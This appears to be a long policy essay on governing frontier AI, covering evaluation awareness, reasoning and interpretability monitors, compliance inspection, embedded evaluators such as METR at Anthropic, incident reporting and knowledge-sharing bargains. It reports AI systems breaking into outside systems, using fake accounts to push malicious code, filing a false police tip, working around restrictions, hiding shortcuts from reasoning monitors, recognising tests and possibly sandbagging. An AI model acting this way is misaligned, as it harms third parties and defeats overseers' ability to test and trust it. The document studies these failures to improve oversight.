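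A safety case can also fail because its author lacks a crucial fact. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly, though it called for more analysis in places. Neither organisation yet knew about the January break-in by an early version of that model. The reviewers could check the reasoning they were shown, but they could not have noticed that an incident was missing from it.

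The conclusions also lack the precision of a chip count. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic was calling it "low". The scientists who met in Venice had asked for quantitative safety cases. Without numbers, two governments could accept the same wording while assuming very different levels of risk.

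Experts can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold its developer set in advance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. It is much easier to determine whether a company trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, even if the answer is less useful.

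### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. This would do no harm if the model behaved the same way in tests as elsewhere. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) calls that consistency "evaluation invariance". Anthropic asks for it in the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

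Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity during automated behaviour tests, and a second model scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the tested model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected at least one of its choices. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

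The percentage of tests a model recognises isn't enough to determine how far to discount its results. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, recognises 40% of them and always behaves perfectly when it does. If it recognises tests more or less at random, the other 1,800 are still good evidence, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises only from one in 1,000 to one in 600. But it might recognise exactly those tests that offer a chance to do something terrible, since they may look the most contrived. The remaining 1,800 would then be easy tasks without such a chance, and passing them would put no limit on how often the model does something terrible when it really can.

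Tests could also make a model look less safe than it is. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation in all four of its break-ins, and a model that thinks nothing real is at stake may behave worse than it would in ordinary use. cheema complains that Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. The criticism is fair, because a regulator can't correct a test score without knowing whether to raise or lower it.

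OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would attack targets it didn't have permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its public safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. A fall that large is unlikely to be luck. But the 0% rate should be reported with the number of tests, because a model could pass 200 out of 200 tasks and still have a true failure rate of 1.5%.

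It is also unclear why the new model did better. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was reasoning at length, according to Forkast. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned. Six days after release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

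Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have had a similar disagreement over Claude. During one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they knew they were being tested. If two expert organisations can't agree on this after studying the same models, an international agency couldn't expect its member states to agree easily.

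The problem seems to be growing. According to the blogger thezvi, OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model detected when it was being tested. In some tests, the model was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

An agency concerned only with misuse would face the same difficulty when it tried to assess what a model could help someone do. A model might hide its knowledge of pathogens by deliberately doing badly on a biology test, which researchers call sandbagging. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses misuse and loss of control separately, but it considers deliberate underperformance in the part on chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if GPT-6 Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A misuse agency could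 find out who was able to run a model by counting chips, but it would still need safety evidence to decide which models to keep from terrorists.

### Reading a model's reasoning and internal activity

Testers can check whether a model behaved well and also try to learn why. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and when a model is about to cheat, the text often reveals it. That makes the text valuable evidence, but a developer can easily make it unreliable.

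Google was training a model with a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to get a good score without doing the task as intended, and mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An inspector who counted only the shortcuts discussed in the reasoning would have overstated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

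Written reasoning may become less informative even if developers leave it alone. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Forkast reports that OpenAI found it easier to monitor GPT-6 Astra from its actions alone. Monitoring actions would help catch a break-in under way, though it gives less warning than reading a stated plan.

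Researchers have therefore tried to read a model's internal activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model. The first turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a description in words. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction more accurate, which should lead the first copy to include useful information in its description.

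When they applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. They had to confirm these findings with other methods because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a description could help with that without accurately describing what the model was doing.

Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools like this on its own systems. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had moved away from its long-term aim of completely explaining their mechanisms. This had proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).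 Lindsey's team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An agency could reasonably accept the tools' output as a reason to investigate a model, but not as proof that the model is safe.

### Turning safety into a compliance question

An agency could avoid judging these arguments itself by checking whether the developer followed a safety procedure, and many safety aims have a procedure that can be checked this way. For example, OpenAI says it introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it, along with stricter isolation and monitoring of everything its agents do. An inspector could check whether OpenAI ran the test before giving employees access, without needing a theory of alignment.

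| Safety aim | Compliance question | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model won't attack outside systems | Did the developer run the agreed test before anyone used the model? | Whether the model behaves the same way outside the test |
| Staff will notice dangerous behaviour | Did the developer monitor every run? | Whether the monitor can recognise the danger |
| Agents can't get out of a test environment | Did an outside team spend two weeks trying to get out, and fail? | Whether a more capable agent would find a way |
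| Warnings lead to action | Did someone with authority to stop the run see each alert within an hour? | Whether that person understood it |

Random sampling works again, because past runs can't change when an inspector selects them. If a company had left its monitoring off in 1% of its runs, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. OpenAI had left its monitoring of the agents' reasoning off for the July tests, so asking whether the monitor was on might have done more good that month than a sophisticated argument about the models' goals.

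Rival governments could also agree on such rules more easily. American and Chinese inspectors might never agree on how likely a model is to deceive its developer, but both can read a log. A state that wanted to punish a developer could cite a definite breach.

A developer can comply with every requirement and still have an unsafe system. In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod in the preceding years, so it would have passed an inspection that checked only whether one existed. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that many of those involved had assumed a plane with a 30-year record was safe anyway and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

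Fixed tests also give developers a reason to train for them. A company that had to pass a known test could keep adjusting its model until it passed, without learning whether it had removed the dangerous tendency or only the signs of it. Google's accident shows how this could happen without dishonesty. A rule requiring developers to reduce the shortcuts visible in a model's reasoning would have counted that training run as progress.

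Rules on the quality of evidence could limit this damage. An agency could require outsiders to write new tests and keep them secret until the day of testing. It could make developers report how many tests they ran, how often the model recognised them, and how it behaved when it did not recognise them. It could also refuse to count a clean result if the model recognised tests more often than an agreed limit. An inspector could check all of these, although scientists would have to choose the numbers and revise them as models changed. Developers release new models every few months, so a list of tests that could be changed only by treaty amendment would soon be out of date.

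An agency can act at once when a developer skips a required test, because that is a breach whether or not the model was dangerous. But even with good rules, passing the test shows only that the developer complied, so it would be a poor reason to let the developer relax the model's isolation or turn off its monitors.

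## Developers as suspects or as partners

Inspectors depend on the developer for much of their evidence, because only its staff know which alerts they ignored and what puzzled them. Inspectors who expect cheating arrive without notice, copy the records before anyone can change them, and threaten penalties. Those who expect honest mistakes need engineers to explain the system and volunteer failures that an outsider would not find. Each approach can undermine the other, because engineers who fear prosecution will disclose as little as they legally can, and inspectors who rely on friendly conversation are easy to fool.

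Suppose a developer discovers that one of its agents broke into an outside system. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding out by themselves and would then fine the developer $100 million, keeping quiet costs it $20 million on average. Reporting the incident makes financial sense only if it costs less than that, so an agency should be much more lenient about incidents that developers report. Surprise visits also help, because if they raised the chance of discovery to 50%, reporting would make financial sense at any cost below $50 million.

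This reasoning applies only to incidents the developer already knows about. A developer that expects a fine for whatever it finds may stop looking for incidents. Anthropic found its 2026 break-ins only because it searched the records of its own tests.

### How other industries get people to talk

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, countries investigate accidents only to prevent further ones, not to assign blame. The country where the plane crashed normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the plane can each send a representative. Governments may not release cockpit recordings or witness statements for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Pilots can therefore admit mistakes with less fear that a prosecutor will use the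 admission, though courts can still hold people responsible in separate proceedings.

A similar rule for AI might have let Australia join an investigation into the OpenAI agent that the Australian prime minister said got into a government website. Governments would first have to decide where an AI incident happens, since the developer and the victim may be in different countries.

Nuclear operators inspect one another through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which they founded in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. A team of experienced staff from other plants spends a few weeks at a power station, observes and interviews workers, and tells the managers where they fall short. The report is confidential, so managers have less reason to hide problems.

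An older American body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also grades plants and reveals the grades at private meetings of chief executives. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, described the resulting peer pressure in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, that pressure worked much better after the federal regulator stepped in. The institute had criticised the plant for years with little effect when the regulator shut it in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the top managers soon left.

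AI companies also have some common interest, because one company's accident could lead to regulation of all of them. But they compete more directly than power stations did in the 1980s, and a reviewer from OpenAI would learn a lot at Anthropic that had nothing to do with safety.

American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, with a legal right to see the records and question managers. The examiners tell a bank privately what to fix, and if it doesn't, the regulator can issue orders, fine it or remove its managers. But supervisors were slow to use these powers on Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 open findings against it when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they hadn't done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

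### Starting with cooperation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a regulator shouldn't decide in advance whether a company is honest. It should begin with persuasion and become harsher only if the company doesn't cooperate. They drew this as a pyramid, with most cases settled by advice at the bottom and fewer reaching each higher step: a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of a licence and finally its loss. If the company reforms, the regulator returns to persuasion.

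Ayres and Braithwaite's reasoning comes partly from game theory. A regulator that always punishes gives honest companies a reason to resist, and one that always persuades invites dishonest companies to exploit it. Cooperating with companies that cooperate and punishing those that cheat works better than either if the regulator and the company expect to keep dealing with each other, because a company that cheats today loses gentle treatment later. The threat of the harshest penalty has to be credible, and companies have to know what would trigger each step towards it. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public interest groups to see what the regulator sees, in case it becomes too friendly with the companies.

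This approach suits AI developers fairly well. An agency could ask for the records of a failed test and judge the developer partly by its answer. But moving up the pyramid takes time, and a dangerous system might escape while the agency was still sending warnings. The agency would need to be able to stop the system at once, whoever was at fault, and use the pyramid to decide how to treat the developer.

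### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Amodei wants outside assessors, known as embedded evaluators, to work inside every leading AI company. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. He cited bank supervisors as a precedent.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, outsiders would see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic began this arrangement in October 2026 with a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have workspace, company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic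 can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories, and it decides what falls within them.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers that the company wouldn't be able to silence the evaluators, which turned out to be only partly true. METR published a major assessment on 5 November, after the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks on the work, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. But METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration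 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could speed up other developers.

METR has also worked under weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report, so they probably knew less that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Deeper access can give evaluators better evidence for their conclusions without giving the public much more reason to believe them.

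METR's access did reveal a discrepancy. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

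Critics mostly attack the comparison with banks. Karpf argues that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks Anthropic's evaluators are more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He also expects evaluators on much lower pay to apply for jobs at Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level salaries of about $400,000 advertised. Bank regulators have had this problem too, and US law makes many senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they have examined.

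Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, writes that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can throw them out. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Gyges also traces $10 million of its funding to Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR says it is funded by donations and that its policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest.

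METR criticized how Anthropic had described its progress, which is some evidence that Anthropic hasn't captured it. The evidence is weak, though, because Amodei had been warning about the same acceleration since September, so METR's finding supported his case for slowing down. A finding that forced Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model would be a much harder test of METR's independence.

Even a completely independent evaluator would have no equivalent of the legal minimum against which bank examiners compare a bank's capital. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. For now, embedded evaluators are closer to accident investigators, who also have to work out what went wrong without a fixed standard.

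| Arrangement | Can the company keep the outsiders out? | Who sees the findings | What happens if the company ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air accident investigation | No | The public, apart from protected recordings and statements | Other authorities may act on the recommendations |
| Nuclear peer review | Yes, by leaving the association | Mainly the operator and the association | Pressure from other operators |
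| Bank supervision | No | The bank and its regulators | Orders, fines or the removal of managers |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | The public, apart from Anthropic's redactions | METR can publish criticism |

### Washington as partner and accuser

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company developing leading models should have:

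1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also keep its models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all the others and makes sure that problems get fixed.

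The layers address both misuse and loss of control, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks it. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility". On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the first break-ins. If so, OpenAI already had people who recognized the danger, and it most needed someone above the executives who would act on their warnings. The fourth layer is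 meant to provide this, but the accord leaves the company to set it up.

In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A legal requirement would address the objection that Anthropic can remove them, but it would not settle who should pay them. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

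The government had treated Anthropic much more harshly in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. A government with this power can act without waiting for a developer to admit a problem. But withdrawing the models did not uncover the January break-in by an early version of Claude, which even Anthropic did not yet know about.

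Developers also had trouble finding out what the government wanted. In early August the White House invited the leading companies to a meeting meant to end confusion about the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Secrecy undermines Ayres and Braithwaite's approach, because a company can't respond to the threat of escalation if it doesn't know what would trigger escalation.

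The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, by contrast, arose because the company wanted assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a threat to security. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

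The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The argument makes sense to someone worried about sabotage, because a supplier that can change a model could disable it in a war. But someone worried about loss of control would see the same ability as a safeguard, since the developer may have to correct or stop a model that misbehaves. Amodei signed the accord at the White House four days after the ruling.

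Anthropic still published its mistakes, disclosing its first three break-ins on 30 July, four weeks after the export order ended. Harsh treatment evidently doesn't always silence a company, but Anthropic markets itself on safety, so it might lose more than its competitors by hiding an incident.

### Where candour broke down

OpenAI also brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR published its findings in late August, and within about five weeks OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October, citing reports that some of the information they allegedly shared might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

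A week later, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers disputed this. Korbak said the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They feared that how the company had talked about their dismissals would discourage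 others from disagreeing openly about safety.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. OpenAI may have had good reason to act, since inviting an evaluator doesn't entitle every employee to decide what to hand over. But even if OpenAI was right, the case could make other employees more cautious, because those who don't know where the limits are have a strong reason to tell evaluators nothing.

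An American bank may not dismiss an employee for telling a federal banking regulator about a possible violation of the law. That protection doesn't cover an AI researcher who talks to a private organisation like METR. An agency that relied on embedded evaluators would need a similar protection and written rules on what staff may share.

In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and seems to have done little harm, but Fortune reported in October that the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, along with other unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company then suspended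 live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Neither a promise to be open nor an ordinary reporting deadline would have helped the police during the weeks before Anthropic noticed the tip. European data protection law normally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach to the authorities, but that period starts only when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. An AI agency would also have to require developers to search their agents' records regularly, so that they couldn't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

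### When the developer works for its government

Companies often admitted serious incidents soon after learning of them. OpenAI, for example, went public one day after connecting its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Companies were much worse at noticing incidents, and Anthropic took seven months to find the one from January. This record leaves out any incidents that a company successfully concealed, so it probably makes developers look more honest than they are. An agency can reasonably rely on developers to help explain an accident, but it needs its own ways to learn that one has happened, such as searchable logs, surprise tests of alarms and reports from victims.

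An international body would find it harder to protect people who report failures, because some developers may be part of the state. An engineer in a military laboratory who told a foreign inspector about a failure could go to prison for revealing secrets. A no-blame rule would protect that engineer only if the government agreed to honour it, and the government might itself have ordered the reckless test that caused the failure.

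Aviation has had a case like this. In January 2020, Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied responsibility for three days. It then led the investigation under Annex 13 because the plane had come down on its territory. Its final report attributed the missile launch to human error by an air defence crew. Dozens of Canadians had died, and Canada's Transportation Safety Board said the report didn't explain the underlying reasons for the launch. A rule against assigning blame can help people speak freely, but here it let a government investigate its own armed forces without explaining why they had fired.

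State ownership alone doesn't make partnership impossible. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) held its founding meeting in Moscow before the Cold War had ended, and its members include state-owned operators from Russia and China. But these operators let foreign reviewers into power stations, not weapons plants. A report on an AI accident may also give rivals useful information about how capable the system is.

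Governments tend to treat their own developers as partners and foreign ones as suspects. IFP, an American think tank, recommends incident reporting and whistleblower protections at home, but better intelligence collection on AI development abroad. In September, US security agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models, which won't have made those companies more willing to share information. An international inspector would have to treat American and Chinese developers alike, although neither government does. The inspector would also lack a credible threat to use against either country if cooperation failed.

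Amodei welcomed the steps the White House took in September towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline requires little candour, since each government decides what to report. It will work best for accidents that the other side would notice anyway. In 1986, the Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl disaster only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. If an AI system escaped its controls inside a secret laboratory but hadn't yet reached outside computers, foreign governments might have nothing to detect.

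## Secrecy to prevent spread, openness to improve safety

An accident that stays secret can happen again somewhere else. In 1983, engineers starting up a reactor at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, found that pushing in its control rods could briefly speed up the nuclear reaction. Chernobyl had the same type of reactor, but nobody had properly warned its operators of the flaw before they pressed the emergency shutdown button in 1986.

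AI developers could repeat one another's mistakes, so safety improves when everyone who builds AI knows what has gone wrong and how to fix it. Nonproliferation instead requires keeping dangerous knowledge among as few people as possible. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues that the secrecy of a military programme would prevent the open research and broad collaboration needed to solve hard technical problems.

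The choice between secrecy and openness is sometimes easy. A warning that agents can leave each other notes through shared software is worth publishing, because other developers can use it to check their own systems and it would do little to help a weapons programme. A leading model's weights should stay secret because they could help such a programme a lot. The choice is harder for discoveries that make AI both safer and more capable.

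### Trading knowledge for restraint

The leader in an AI race may gain by sharing knowledge with a rival if the rival stops racing in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model this bargain mathematically and compare it to the exchange of nuclear help for restraint in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In the model, two states develop AI over many periods, and one starts ahead. In each period, a state chooses whether to pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. After an unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches "transformative AI". It then benefits in every later period, while the other state loses.

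The bargain works like this:

1. The laggard stops doing research.
2. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same.
3. If either side cheats, the deal ends for good and they go back to competing.

The leader keeps the final discovery to itself, so it is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets a growing stock of tested technology free. Both have fewer accidents because only the leader experiments.

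In one example, research costs a state 1 per period, and accidents from each state's research reduce each side's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period. The bargain therefore saves the leader 0.25 per period and the laggard 1.25. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if they share it, so the leader loses 0.45 per period for each discovery it hands over.

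With these numbers, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. If the leader is three or more ahead, it would rather race because it will probably win anyway and can keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

Lowering the stakes can prevent a deal. When the penalty for losing the race falls from 4 per period to 1 in the model, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader has so little to fear that it would never share. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far behind may give up without a deal, and if they are worth a lot, both sides race whatever the gap.

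The leader could offer money instead, but the gap would then grow while the laggard did nothing. Eventually the leader could stop paying without fearing a race. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing before it fell too far behind, and a leader that foresaw *that* might never pay at all. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. (For some values in the model, though, only money works.)

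The bargain can also survive poor monitoring. Stafford and Trager tried one version in which the leader couldn't see whether the laggard was secretly doing research, and another in which the laggard couldn't see the leader's discoveries and expected one at regular intervals. The bargain held in both versions for some parameter values. Cheating is less attractive when transformative AI is far off, and when accidents are likely, because an accident would expose the secret research.

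The United States and China seem unlikely to make this bargain soon. China would have to accept the United States getting transformative AI first, which may be what Chinese leaders most want to prevent. The United States may also have less to offer than it does in the model. If Chinese companies are already learning from American AI models through distillation, as US security agencies allege, China is getting some of the knowledge without promising anything.

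The model also leaves out the danger that the leader loses control of transformative AI, since it assumes that whoever develops it first benefits. Stafford and Trager expect a leader without a competitor to feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. That would help, but everyone else would still depend on one state to develop transformative AI without losing control of it.

The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the bargain some support. By the end of 1966, the superpowers had agreed that the treaty should stop the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to other states. Many of those states objected to giving up the bomb for nothing, and the final text promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology.

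But some of the studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek or acquire weapons. One of these studies also found that countries in the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes a "robust debate" about whether the arrangement has done more harm than good. An AI version would probably be riskier, because developers use much the same techniques to build a helpful model and a dangerous one, whereas a power station is at least a different machine from a bomb.

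### Safety topics that rivals could share

Rivals could begin with subjects that give away less. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four areas of safety work by asking whether cooperation could:

- make the most advanced AI more capable
- help a rival more than oneself
- expose other sensitive information, such as weak points in a country's computer networks
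- give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software

| Area | More capable AI | Help to a rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Methods of verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
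| Shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are the easier places to start. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows. Verification checks a claim, such as that a developer trained a model on particular data, whereas an evaluation is meant to reveal something new about the model. Evaluations of a model's skill at biology or hacking also require expert knowledge that governments may want to keep secret.

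The ranking covers only the risks of cooperation. Writing down common knowledge is safe partly because it adds so little. It won't solve alignment, but it could prevent accidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI had neglected some well-known precautions.

A good precedent for sharing a safety device with an enemy dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. More complex devices are harder to share, because scientists from both sides have to work closely together and may accidentally reveal secrets.

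Few AI safety methods can be separated from a system's capabilities as easily as a lock can be separated from what it secures. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the best-known methods, people judge a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Developers use it to discourage harmful answers, but it also makes a model better at following instructions. The two effects are hard to separate because an AI system that does what its developer wants is usually both safer and a better product. If it also needs less supervision, it can do more work, including research on the next system.

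Testing has a similar side effect. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers have to get its best performance, and the techniques they use may be useful to anyone. For example, asking a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers built the instruction into some later models. Methods for supervising agents are safer to share. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could jointly evaluate monitoring systems without most of the risks of evaluating the models themselves.

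### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Competitors can use evidence that AI development is becoming dangerous to learn how to speed up their own work, which is why Anthropic removed so much from METR's report of 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw internal data on test scores, the computing used for training, the number of employees and how much they used AI.

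METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, based mainly on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures models' general ability. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but it was very unsure.

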